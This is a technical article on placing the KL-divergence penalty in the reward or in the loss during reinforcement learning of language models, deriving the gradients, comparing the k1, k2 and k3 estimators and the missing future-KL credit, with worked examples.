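# Per-token KL loss terms and the credit they leave out for future tokens

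## The KL penalty and the two places it can go

Reinforcement learning is now a standard late stage in training large language models. The model generates answers to prompts, a scoring rule grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make highly graded answers more probable. This can move the model far from its starting point, so many training recipes add a penalty for distance. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

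A programmer can subtract the KL penalty from the reward, before the algorithm works out how good each token was, or add it to the training loss as a separate term. If a model made only one choice per answer, the two methods would have the same effect, given a suitable estimate of the divergence. But a language model makes hundreds of choices per answer, and each choice affects the context for later ones. Putting the penalty in the reward penalizes an early token for the later divergence it leads to as well as its own, while a separate per-token loss term penalizes each token only for its own.

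### Responses as sequences of choices

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, which maps each state to a probability distribution over actions.

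Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the response, and $s_t=(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$ for the prefix from which the policy $\pi_\theta$ chooses token $t$. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its choices:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

The reward $R$ is given once, at the end, and individual tokens are not scored. It may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from a checking program. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) uses a checker that extracts the final answer to a math problem and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution.

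The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. One reason to stay near it is that the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Patel imagines a reward model that has only ever compared well-written answers and so has learned to look at formatting; a policy trained hard against it could end up producing beautifully formatted nonsense. Shah and colleagues add drift in the model's language and the forgetting of earlier skills to the list of things that the penalty should prevent. The objective is then expected reward minus $\beta$ times the sequence-level KL:

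$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a large $\beta$ penalises drift strongly, while a small one lets the model pursue reward more aggressively. Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many code bases for training reasoning models now switch the penalty off, which is equivalent to setting $\beta = 0$.

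The second expectation is over responses sampled from the policy. Most authors call this direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the reverse KL, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert\pi_\theta)$.

### From whole responses to single tokens

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log-ratio of a whole response splits into one log-ratio per token,

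$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t).$$

Hold a prefix $s_t$ fixed and average $\delta_t$ over the tokens that the policy might choose there. By definition the result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Averaging over prefixes as well gives the chain rule for KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

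This is an expected sum of token-level divergences, with the expectation taken over prefixes sampled from the policy. Changing $\theta$ therefore changes both how far apart the two distributions are at each prefix and how often the policy reaches that prefix.

For example, a response might have two tokens, the first of which is A or B. The policy and the reference both choose each with probability one half. After A, their next-token distributions are identical. After B, the policy always writes a token to which the reference gives probability 0.135, a log-ratio of 2. The next-token KL is therefore 0 at the first position, and at the second it is 0 after A and 2 after B, so the sequence-level KL is 1. If the policy instead chooses B only 40 per cent of the time and nothing else changes, the next-token KL at the first position rises from 0 to about 0.02. But the expected KL at the second position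 falls from 1 to 0.8 because the policy reaches B less often, so the sequence-level KL falls to about 0.82.

Nobody computes these sums exactly for a real model. Tang and Munos point out that the number of possible responses is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum length. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports that computing the divergence over the entire vocabulary takes a lot of memory even at a single position, so implementations usually estimate it from the one sampled token.

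### The score-function gradient

Drawing a token is not a differentiable operation, and the reward is often a black box, so one cannot find the gradient of $J$ by passing derivatives back through the response. The score-function method, which Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, gets round this. Lambert derives it from the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Applied to the expected reward, the identity gives

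$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The score of token $t$, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more probable. The algorithm moves the parameters along this direction in proportion to the reward.

At any fixed prefix, the scores average to zero because the next-token probabilities sum to one. A term that multiplies the score of token $t$ by a number settled before that token therefore adds nothing to the expected gradient. If a response earns rewards $r_1,\dots,r_T$, those earned before token $t$ drop out, leaving the return-to-go, $G_t=\sum_{s\ge t}r_s$. Discounting would shrink later rewards, but Lambert reports that virtually all language-model training does without it. For the same reason, we can subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$, an estimate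 of the return made before seeing the token, to reduce noise. The difference $A_t=G_t-b(s_t)$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the return was than expected, given this token. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to supply the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

The KL term needs one more step because the log-ratio inside its expectation also depends on $\theta$. Differentiating the log-ratio produces an extra term, the average of the summed scores, which is zero. We can therefore treat each log-ratio as a fixed number and $-\beta\delta_t$ as an ordinary reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) writes the gradient of the whole objective in this form, with a KL-regularised reward multiplying the score of the response.

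### The two placements

With the KL in the reward, the computation for one response is as follows, where `stop_gradient` treats a number as a constant.

```
delta = logp_policy - logp_ref           # one log-ratio per token
r     = -beta * stop_gradient(delta)
r[T]  = r[T] + R                         # terminal reward on last token
G[t]  = r[t] + r[t+1] + ... + r[T]       # return-to-go
A     = G - baseline
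loss  = -sum(stop_gradient(A) * logp_policy)
```

With a KL loss term, the rewards contain only $R$, and the penalty enters on the last line:

```
r     = 0 at every token
r[T]  = R
G[t]  = r[t] + r[t+1] + ... + r[T]       # equals R for every t
A     = G - baseline
loss  = -sum(stop_gradient(A) * logp_policy)
        + beta * sum(kl_estimate(logp_policy, logp_ref))
```

The first program turns a single terminal reward into a list of $T$ rewards, and the fourth line sums them from each token to the end, so every later log-ratio enters the advantage of every earlier token. In the second program, the penalty at position $t$ depends only on the two log-probabilities at that position. As Shah and colleagues note, automatic differentiation cannot pass back through the sampling that produced the response, and sampling is the only link between token $t$ and later prefixes.

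Lambert associates the first convention with PPO and RLOO, and the second with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek. RLOO sums the log-ratios over the response and gives every token the same total. By the argument above, the log-ratios that precede a given token average out.

### Three estimators and their derivatives

The second program doesn't specify how to compute `kl_estimate`. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes the three formulas programmers usually choose from. The simplest, $k_1$, is the log-ratio $\delta$ itself. It has the right mean, but it has high variance and is often negative, though a divergence never is. The second, $k_2=\tfrac12\delta^2$, is never negative, but its mean is slightly wrong. The third, $k_3=e^{-\delta}-1+\delta$, is $k_1$ plus the probability ratio minus one. The added term has mean zero, so $k_3$ has the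 right mean, and it is never negative.

Schulman tested all three on a pair of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. At a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviations were closer, at 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value, but $k_2$ now had a bias of 25 per cent. These figures suggest that $k_3$ is the best of the three for estimating the value of the divergence, but they don't measure its derivative, which is the only way a loss term affects the model.

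Tang and Munos worked out the derivatives. Fix one prefix, differentiate each formula for the sampled token, and average over the tokens that the policy might have sampled there:

| Estimator | Formula | Gradient for one sample | Average gradient at a fixed prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $\delta$ | $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ | $0$ |
| $k_2$ | $\tfrac12\delta^2$ | $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
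| $k_3$ | $e^{-\delta}-1+\delta$ | $(1-e^{-\delta})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert\pi_\theta)$ |

For $k_1$, the derivative is the score, which averages to zero, so the loss term adds noise without any average pull towards the reference. $k_2$ is a biased estimator of the KL's value, but its derivative is the log-ratio times the score, exactly what the score-function method gives for the reverse KL. The derivative of $k_3$ includes the factor $e^{-\delta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which converts an average over the policy's tokens into an average over the reference's tokens, so the result is the gradient of the forward KL instead. Tang and Munos call this regularising effect incidental. It comes entirely from the zero-mean quantity that Schulman added to reduce variance. If that quantity is scaled by a factor $\lambda$, the pull towards the reference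 scales with it and vanishes at $\lambda=0$.

They tested this on a problem with a single choice among 100 answers, starting the policy away from the reference and descending on each gradient. The divergence fell as expected under the $k_2$ gradient, fell more slowly under the $k_3$ gradient, and grew under the $k_1$ gradient. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a similar ranking in the training of diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right. In that setting, $k_1$ let the policy drift unconstrained and $k_3$ produced spikes in the gradient, and the paper endorses only $k_2$ of the three.

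When the KL penalty goes in the reward, the ranking of the estimators changes and $k_1$ is the correct choice, because the program uses the estimate's value without differentiating it. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) spells out for distillation that a log-ratio reward is $-k_1$. Shah and colleagues show that using $k_3$ in the reward instead gives a biased gradient; at a single prefix, the update descends on the reverse KL while ascending on the forward KL.

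### A wrong estimator is not the same fault as missing credit

Discussions of KL loss terms often conflate two problems. The first, which concerns a single token, is that differentiating $k_1$ or $k_3$ does not give the gradient of the next-token reverse KL. One fix is to use $k_2$ instead. Another, which Shah and colleagues report from work by Zhang and colleagues, is to multiply $k_1$ or $k_3$ by the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the policy that drew the sample, and differentiate the product. With enough memory, one can compute the next-token KL over the whole vocabulary instead of estimating it from a sample.

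None of these repairs addresses the other problem, which is that the loss term omits a token's effect on the divergence of later tokens. Tang and Munos state that a token-level loss with an unbiased token-level gradient still yields only part of the sequence-level gradient. The missing part consists of each token's score multiplied by the log-ratios that come after it. $k_3$ is slightly worse, because its summed gradients are not even part of the gradient of the opposite sequence-level KL. That divergence averages over responses sampled from the reference model, but the samples here come from the policy.

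Each fault can occur without the other. A $k_3$ penalty in the reward passes later penalties back to earlier tokens, but they are the wrong penalties. A $k_2$ loss term at each token has the right local gradient but passes nothing back. Applying $k_2$ once to the whole response means squaring the summed log-ratio $\sum_t\delta_t$ instead of each $\delta_t$. The derivative is then that sum times the sum of all the scores, which multiplies early scores by later log-ratios, and Tang and Munos list this expression among the correct estimates of the full gradient. Credit therefore fails to reach earlier tokens because the $k_2$ loss is applied to each token separately, not because of the estimator.

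In the two-token example with $R = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, putting $k_1$ in the reward gives a response a return-to-go of −2 at its first token if it begins with B and 0 if it begins with A. Subtracting the average, −1, gives advantages of −1 for B and +1 for A, so the update makes B less likely. If the penalty is a loss term instead, $k_2$ and $k_3$ have zero gradient at the first token on every sample, because the log-ratio there is 0 for both A and B. The exact next-token KL over the whole vocabulary also has zero gradient there.

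## The gradient of each placement, derived

The training objective contains the sequence-level KL, so a correct penalty should move the parameters along the gradient of that KL. Deriving this gradient token by token shows which part of it each placement supplies. Below, $g_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ is the score of token $t$, and $D(y)=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\delta_j$ is the total log-ratio of a response $y$.

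### Expanding the sequence-level gradient

The sequence-level KL is a weighted sum over every possible response, $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,D(y)$. The parameters appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=\sum_y D(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta D(y).$$

The second term is the average of the summed scores, which is zero. In the first term, the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns the sum back into an average over sampled responses, and the log-probability of the response splits into tokens:

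$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\Big[D(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\delta_j\,g_t\Big].$$

This is a $T$-by-$T$ grid of products, each pairing the score at position $t$ with the log-ratio at position $j$. Tang and Munos take the same route in an appendix and then simplify the grid according to whether $j$ comes before, at or after $t$. (Their appendix defines a symbol $\rho_t$ as the log-ratio and then writes $\log\rho_t$ for the same thing, a slip that does not affect the argument.)

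Take $j<t$ first. The prefix $s_t$ already fixes $\delta_j$, so the log-ratio comes outside the average over $y_t$ and the product vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_j\,g_t]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_j\,\mathbb{E}[g_t\mid s_t]\big]=0\qquad(j<t).$$

For $j>t$ the same step fails. The later log-ratio depends on tokens that the policy has not yet written, and the policy will choose those tokens in a context that includes $y_t$. The most one can do is hold token $t$ fixed and average over what follows:

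$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_j\,g_t]=\mathbb{E}\big[g_t\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_j\mid s_t,y_t]\big]\qquad(j>t).$$

The inner average can differ from one choice of $y_t$ to another. It therefore has to stay inside, and the product does not in general average to zero. Dropping the past and keeping the rest gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\,g_t\Big]}_{\text{local KL gradient}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\sum_{j>t}\delta_j\Big]}_{\text{future-KL term}}.$$

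A per-token loss with the right derivative gives only the first sum. Putting the KL in the reward gives both sums, which together multiply each score by $\sum_{j\ge t}\delta_j$, the return-to-go of the log-ratios.

For a response of 1,000 tokens, the full grid has a million products. Of these, 499,500 pair a score with an earlier log-ratio and average to zero, 1,000 are local, and 499,500 make up the future-KL term. The number of future products doesn't measure the size of that term, because many of them may average to nearly zero.

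Their size depends on how much the choice of token matters for what comes later. Let $F_t(v)$ be the expected sum of later log-ratios if the policy writes token $v$ at prefix $s_t$. By the chain rule, this is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the rest of the response, given that it continues from $v$. The contribution of prefix $s_t$ to the future-KL term is then

$$\sum_v F_t(v)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t).$$

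The probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and adding the same constant to every $F_t(v)$ does not change the future-KL term. The term is therefore zero at any prefix where every possible token leads to the same amount of later divergence, however large that amount is.

Zhang and Ba (2026) derive the same two sums in *EMA Policy Gradient* but argue for the shorter one. They accept that the longer sum may look more correct for the stated objective, but hold that it does not help in training reasoning models, whose responses are long and whose rewards are reliable. This is a choice of what Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, calls temporal credit, meaning which number should multiply a sampled token's score.

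### The omitted part as a change in the prefixes

The same split follows from a different starting point, one that makes no mention of later tokens. Let $d_\theta(s)$ be the probability that the policy reaches prefix $s$, and let $K_\theta(s)$ be the next-token KL there. The chain rule writes the sequence-level KL as $\sum_s d_\theta(s)K_\theta(s)$, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=\sum_s d_\theta(s)\,\nabla_\theta K_\theta(s)+\sum_s K_\theta(s)\,\nabla_\theta d_\theta(s).$$

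The first sum is the local KL gradient, which changes the next-token distributions while holding the frequency of each prefix fixed. The second sum changes how often the policy reaches prefixes where the two models disagree.

The second sum is the future-KL term. The probability of reaching $s_t$, $d_\theta(s_t)$, is a product of the probabilities of the tokens before it, so its gradient is $d_\theta(s_t)$ times the sum of the earlier scores. Each next-token KL therefore multiplies the scores of all the tokens that led to it. If we group these products by score, each score multiplies the sum of the next-token KLs after it. Replacing each $K_\theta(s_j)$ with the sampled $\delta_j$ leaves the average unchanged and gives the future-KL term. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) makes the reverse substitution to estimate the divergence.

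In the two-token example, the policy and the reference both choose A or B with probability one half, and the later KL is 0 after A and 2 after B. Let $a$ be the logit of B, so that the probability of B is $p=1/(1+e^{-a})$ and $dp/da=p(1-p)=0.25$. The local gradient at the first token is zero because the two distributions agree there. The change in prefix probabilities contributes $2\times0.25=0.5$. The score of B with respect to $a$ is $1-p=0.5$ and the score of A is $-p=-0.5$, so the average of score times later log-ratio is also $0.5\times0.5\times2+0.5\times(-0.5)\times0=0.5$.

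This reading also explains how two objectives can have the same value but different gradients. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that a sequence-level objective fixes where the prefixes must come from, whereas a token-level objective leaves their source open. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) define the token-level objective with prefixes drawn from a stop-gradient copy of the policy, which has the same parameters but is treated as a constant during differentiation. Ordinary training code also treats the policy that generates the prefixes as a constant by default.

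For the same reason, an exact next-token KL over the whole vocabulary does not restore the missing part of the gradient. It removes the sampling of $y_t$, but the prefix is still a sample. Tang and Munos call the missing part the score-function derivative, which comes from the distribution of the samples.

### Four tokens by hand

Suppose the policy writes a four-token response with log-ratios 0.1, 0, 0.8 and −0.1. The response receives a terminal reward of $R=1$, and $\beta=0.1$. With the KL in the reward, the first three tokens have rewards of −0.01, 0 and −0.08. The last token has a reward of 1.01, which is the terminal reward plus 0.01 from its negative log-ratio. Summing from the right gives returns-to-go of 1.01 at the fourth token, $1.01-0.08=0.93$ at the third, 0.93 at the second and 0.92 at the first.

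When the KL term is in the loss, the return is 1 at every position. A $k_2$ loss, which has the correct local gradient, subtracts $\beta\delta_t$ from the weight on each token's own score.

| Token | Log-ratio | Weight, KL in the reward | Weight, KL loss term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.99 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.93 | 1.00 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.92 | +0.01 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 |

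The last column is $-\beta\sum_{j>t}\delta_j$, the sampled future-KL term. Most of the divergence in this response occurs at the third token. The loss term lowers the weight of that token and leaves the second at exactly 1, while the KL in the reward lowers the weights of the first three tokens. The third token's weight is slightly higher with the KL in the reward than with the loss term because it also receives credit for the fourth token, which the policy gave less probability than the reference did.

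Algorithms seldom use the raw return, so a gap of 0.07 can matter even when the reward is 1. If every response to the prompt is correct and the baseline is 1, the task reward cancels and only the penalty remains. The weights are then −0.08, −0.07, −0.07 and 0.01 with the KL in the reward, and −0.01, 0, −0.08 and 0.01 with the KL as a loss term. The first token's penalty is eight times as large when the KL is in the reward.

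A single sample cannot establish that the second token caused the divergence at the third. The policy might have written an unusual third token whatever the second had been. If so, samples with other second tokens would show the same later log-ratio, and the penalties on the second token would cancel on average because the scores average to zero. Only the part of the later divergence that varies with the choice of second token contributes to the expected gradient. The rest adds noise that shrinks as more samples are averaged.

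### What a critic does with the later penalties

PPO does not normally use the raw return-to-go. It combines the observed rewards with the predictions of its value network, the critic, by generalised advantage estimation (GAE). If the rewards contain the KL penalty, a critic trained on the returns learns to predict the remaining penalty together with the task reward:

$$V(s_t)\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[R-\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\delta_j\ \Big|\ s_t\Big].$$

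GAE begins with the one-step error of these predictions, $e_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, where the value after the final token is zero. (Most papers call this error $\delta_t$, a letter that here already means the log-ratio.) The advantage is a weighted sum of the current and later errors, with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l e_{t+l}=-V(s_t)+\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l r_{t+l}+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge1}\lambda^{l-1}V(s_{t+l}).$$

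Collecting the values by position gives the second form, which shows that a later penalty reaches an earlier token in two ways. A log-ratio $l$ positions ahead enters directly through $r_{t+l}$, with weight $\lambda^l$. The rest of its effect comes through the critic's predictions at the prefixes in between.

At $\lambda=1$ the advantage is the return-to-go minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic acts only as a baseline. At $\lambda=0$ the advantage is $r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, so all the future credit comes from the difference between the critic's two predictions. For example, suppose the second token of the sample and one alternative each had probability one half under both models. Suppose also that the chosen token always leads to the later log-ratios in the table, that the alternative leads to no later divergence, and that both lead to a correct answer. An exact critic then gives a value of 0.93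 after the chosen token, 1 after the alternative, and 0.965 before the choice. The one-step advantage of the chosen token is $0+0.93-0.965=-0.035$, so it is penalized even though its own log-ratio is zero.

If the critic is exact, $\lambda$ has no effect on the expected gradient, because it only changes the weights on the later errors $e_{t+l}$, and each of these has mean zero given the prefix at which it arises. Lowering $\lambda$ then only reduces the noise from sampled continuations.

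Real critics make errors, and $\lambda$ determines how much the future credit depends on the critic's predictions. With $\lambda=0.95$, a log-ratio 14 tokens ahead enters directly with a weight of 0.49, and one 100 tokens ahead with a weight of 0.006. In a long response, nearly all the credit for distant divergence therefore passes through the critic. In the extreme case, the critic has learned the task reward but nothing about the penalty. If it predicts 1 at every prefix of the sample, the advantages are as follows.

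| $\lambda$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.080 | −0.070 | −0.070 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | −0.068 | −0.064 | −0.071 | 0.010 |
| 0 | −0.010 | 0 | −0.080 | 0.010 |

The top row equals the weights with the KL in the reward, minus the baseline of 1, and the bottom row equals the weights with the loss term. So if the critic does not account for the penalty, changing $\lambda$ moves the gradient between the two placements, and putting the KL in the reward can still give the local gradient. With a good critic, no value of $\lambda$ has this effect.

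Distillation code that treats the log-ratio as a reward could use the same techniques. Zhang describes a version called GAE-OPD, but presents it as a design hypothesis rather than an established method.

### The local gradient has no objective of its own

In general, the loss term does not optimise any other measure of distance, so it cannot be defended on those grounds. The test for this is standard calculus. If a vector of partial derivatives comes from a smooth function, differentiating its first component by the second parameter must give the same result as differentiating its second component by the first.

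A model with two binary choices and one parameter for each fails the test. The first token is B with probability $p$, whose logit is $a$. After B, the policy chooses between two further tokens, picking one of them with probability $q$, whose logit is $b$. After A the policy and the reference agree and no parameter is involved. The reference probabilities are $p_0$ and $q_0$. Writing $\operatorname{logit}p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the two components of the local KL gradient are

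$$U_a=p(1-p)\,(\operatorname{logit}p-\operatorname{logit}p_0),$$
$$U_b=p\;q(1-q)\,(\operatorname{logit}q-\operatorname{logit}q_0).$$

The factor $p$ in the second line is there because only a fraction $p$ of the sampled responses reach the second choice. Now take the cross-derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial U_a}{\partial b}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial U_b}{\partial a}=p(1-p)\,q(1-q)\,(\operatorname{logit}q-\operatorname{logit}q_0).$$

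The two cross-derivatives agree only when $q=q_0$. With $p=0.5$, $q=0.8$ and $q_0=0.5$, for instance, the first is zero and the second is about 0.055. Changing the first parameter alters the update to the second parameter because it changes how many samples arrive there, but changing the second parameter doesn't affect the update to the first.

The future-KL term fixes this mismatch by adding $p(1-p)K(q)$ to the first component, where $K(q)$ is the next-token KL after B. The derivative of this addition with respect to $b$ is $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)\,(\operatorname{logit}q-\operatorname{logit}q_0)$, which equals the other cross-derivative.

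A closed loop shows that the local gradient is not the gradient of any function of the parameters. In this example, both reference probabilities are one half and the model starts at $p=0.2$, $q=0.5$. We raise $q$ to 0.8, raise $p$ to 0.8, return $q$ to 0.5 and finally return $p$ to 0.2. According to the local gradient, raising $q$ increases the penalty by 0.039, because the policy seldom reaches the second choice when $p=0.2$. Lowering $q$ decreases the penalty by 0.154, because the policy usually reaches that choice when $p=0.8$. The two changes in $p$ cancel. The implied penalty therefore falls by about 0.12 around the loop, whereas any function of the parameters would return to its starting value.

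Adding the task reward does not help, because the expected reward has a true gradient, which leaves the sum of the two asymmetric. However, the local gradient is complete if the response is one token long, and so has no later prefixes, or if the parameters cannot influence which prefixes occur.

Each update still reduces the next-token KL averaged over the prefixes in the current batch, but the next batch weights the prefixes differently. In a model like this one, with separate parameters for each prefix, dividing $U_b$ by $p$ gives the gradient of the unweighted sum of the two next-token KLs, so small steps along the local gradient reduce that sum. A neural network uses the same parameters at every prefix, which rules out that rescaling in general. To find where training with a loss term settles, one therefore has to find where the update is zero instead of maximising a formula.

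### Other divergences

Nothing in the argument depended on the reverse KL in particular. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, prove a general version for penalties of the form $\sum_i f(u_i)$, where $u_i=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)/\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s_i)=e^{-\delta_i}$ and $f$ is a differentiable convex function. Different choices of $f$ give different members of the family of f-divergences, to which both directions of the KL belong. Their objective is

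$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(\mathbb{E}_y[R]\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T}f(u_i)\Big],$$

where the function $\ell$ allows for algorithms that rescale rewards prompt by prompt, as group normalisation does. For ordinary expected reward, $\ell(p)=p$. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, with samples from the current policy, the gradient is the average of $\sum_i w_i\,g_i$, with weights

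$$w_i=A_i-\beta\Big[\,f(u_i)-f'(u_i)\,u_i+\sum_{j>i}f(u_j)\Big],\qquad A_i=\ell'\big(\mathbb{E}_y[R]\big)R-b(s_i).$$

Differentiating $f(u_i)$ directly gives the bracket's $-f'(u_i)u_i$ term, which multiplies the score. The minus sign arises because raising a token's log-probability lowers its ratio $u_i$. The bracket's other terms come from the score-function identity, which multiplies the score by all the penalties the token can affect, namely its own and those of later tokens. The derivative $\ell'$ multiplies the reward and does not appear in the bracket.

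A sampled loss term produces only $-f'(u_i)u_i$. The gradient in the theorem also includes the token's own $f(u_i)$ and the later $f(u_j)$. Omitting $f(u_i)$ makes the derivative wrong at a single prefix, and omitting the later $f(u_j)$ leaves out the credit for future tokens. For the three usual estimators, the formula gives the following penalty weights on the score of token $i$.

| Penalty | Own-token weight, full gradient | Own-token weight, loss term | Later-token weight, full gradient |
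|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $\delta_i+1$ | $1$ | $\sum_{j>i}\delta_j$ |
| $k_2$ | $\delta_i+\tfrac12\delta_i^2$ | $\delta_i$ | $\sum_{j>i}\tfrac12\delta_j^2$ |
| $k_3$ | $\delta_i$ | $1-e^{-\delta_i}$ | $\sum_{j>i}k_{3,j}$ |

The 1 in the first row averages to zero in the gradient, which leaves $\delta_i$ and gives the reverse-KL gradient. The third row has the same mean as the first because its own-token weight is $\delta_i$ and each later $k_3$ has the same mean as the later log-ratio, since both are unbiased estimates of the next-token KL. The two rows can differ widely on one sample. For the four-token response, the penalty at the first token, before multiplication by $\beta$, is 0.80 with $k_1$ and 0.35 with $k_3$.

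This also explains the error that Shah and colleagues found in using $k_3$ as a reward. A reward treats the estimate as a constant and so omits its direct derivative, which makes the own-token weight $k_{3,i}$ instead of $\delta_i$. The later penalties are right on average, so this weight is the only error.

The second row shows why $k_2$ works as a loss. Its full gradient would include $\tfrac12\delta_i^2$ and would belong to a different objective, the expected squared log-ratio. Automatic differentiation drops that piece, and what remains happens to be the local gradient of the reverse KL. (This $f$ is not convex everywhere, but the calculation needs only differentiability.)

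### A reference tilted towards agreement

Strauss and colleagues describe the future-KL term in yet another way. They study distillation, where a student model takes the place of the policy and its teacher the place of the reference, but the result holds for any reference that gives every token positive probability. At each prefix, reweight the reference by how much later divergence each token leads to:

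$$\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid s_t)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid s_t)\,e^{-F_t(v)}.$$

Their Proposition 1 states that the derivative of the sequence-level KL with respect to any logit at prefix $s_t$ equals

$$\pi_\theta(s_t\mid x)\;\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\Vert\,\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta(s_t\mid x)$ is the probability of reaching the prefix, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the tilted reference stays fixed during differentiation. The tilted reference coincides with the original one if and only if $F_t(v)$ is the same for every token $v$. The parameters affect the KL only through the logits, so the equality extends to the gradient with respect to $\theta$.

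One can check the proposition by expanding the KL to the tilted reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\,F_t(v)+\log Z,$$

with every distribution taken at $s_t$ and $Z$ a normalising constant. Holding $F_t$ and $Z$ fixed and differentiating, the first term gives the local KL gradient and the second gives the future-KL term.

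In the two-token example, the reference chooses B half the time. Since $F=2$ after B and 0 after A, the tilted reference chooses B with probability $e^{-2}/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 12 per cent. A per-token loss keeps the policy's probability of choosing B at its current 50 per cent, while the sequence-level gradient moves it towards 12 per cent.

The target moves during training because $F_t$ depends on the current policy. If the policy learns to match the reference after B, the later divergence falls to zero, the tilt disappears, and the pull returns to 50 per cent. Strauss and colleagues infer from this that the policy tends to learn in reverse order, so the logits at early positions may settle only once the later positions match. They also point out that the tilt does not depend on how likely a token is under the reference. A token that is improbable under the reference can therefore gain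 from the tilt if the two models agree about everything that follows. An end-of-response token is a simple case, since nothing follows it and its later divergence is zero. Strauss and colleagues connect their analysis with earlier reports that sequence-level distillation produces overly short outputs.

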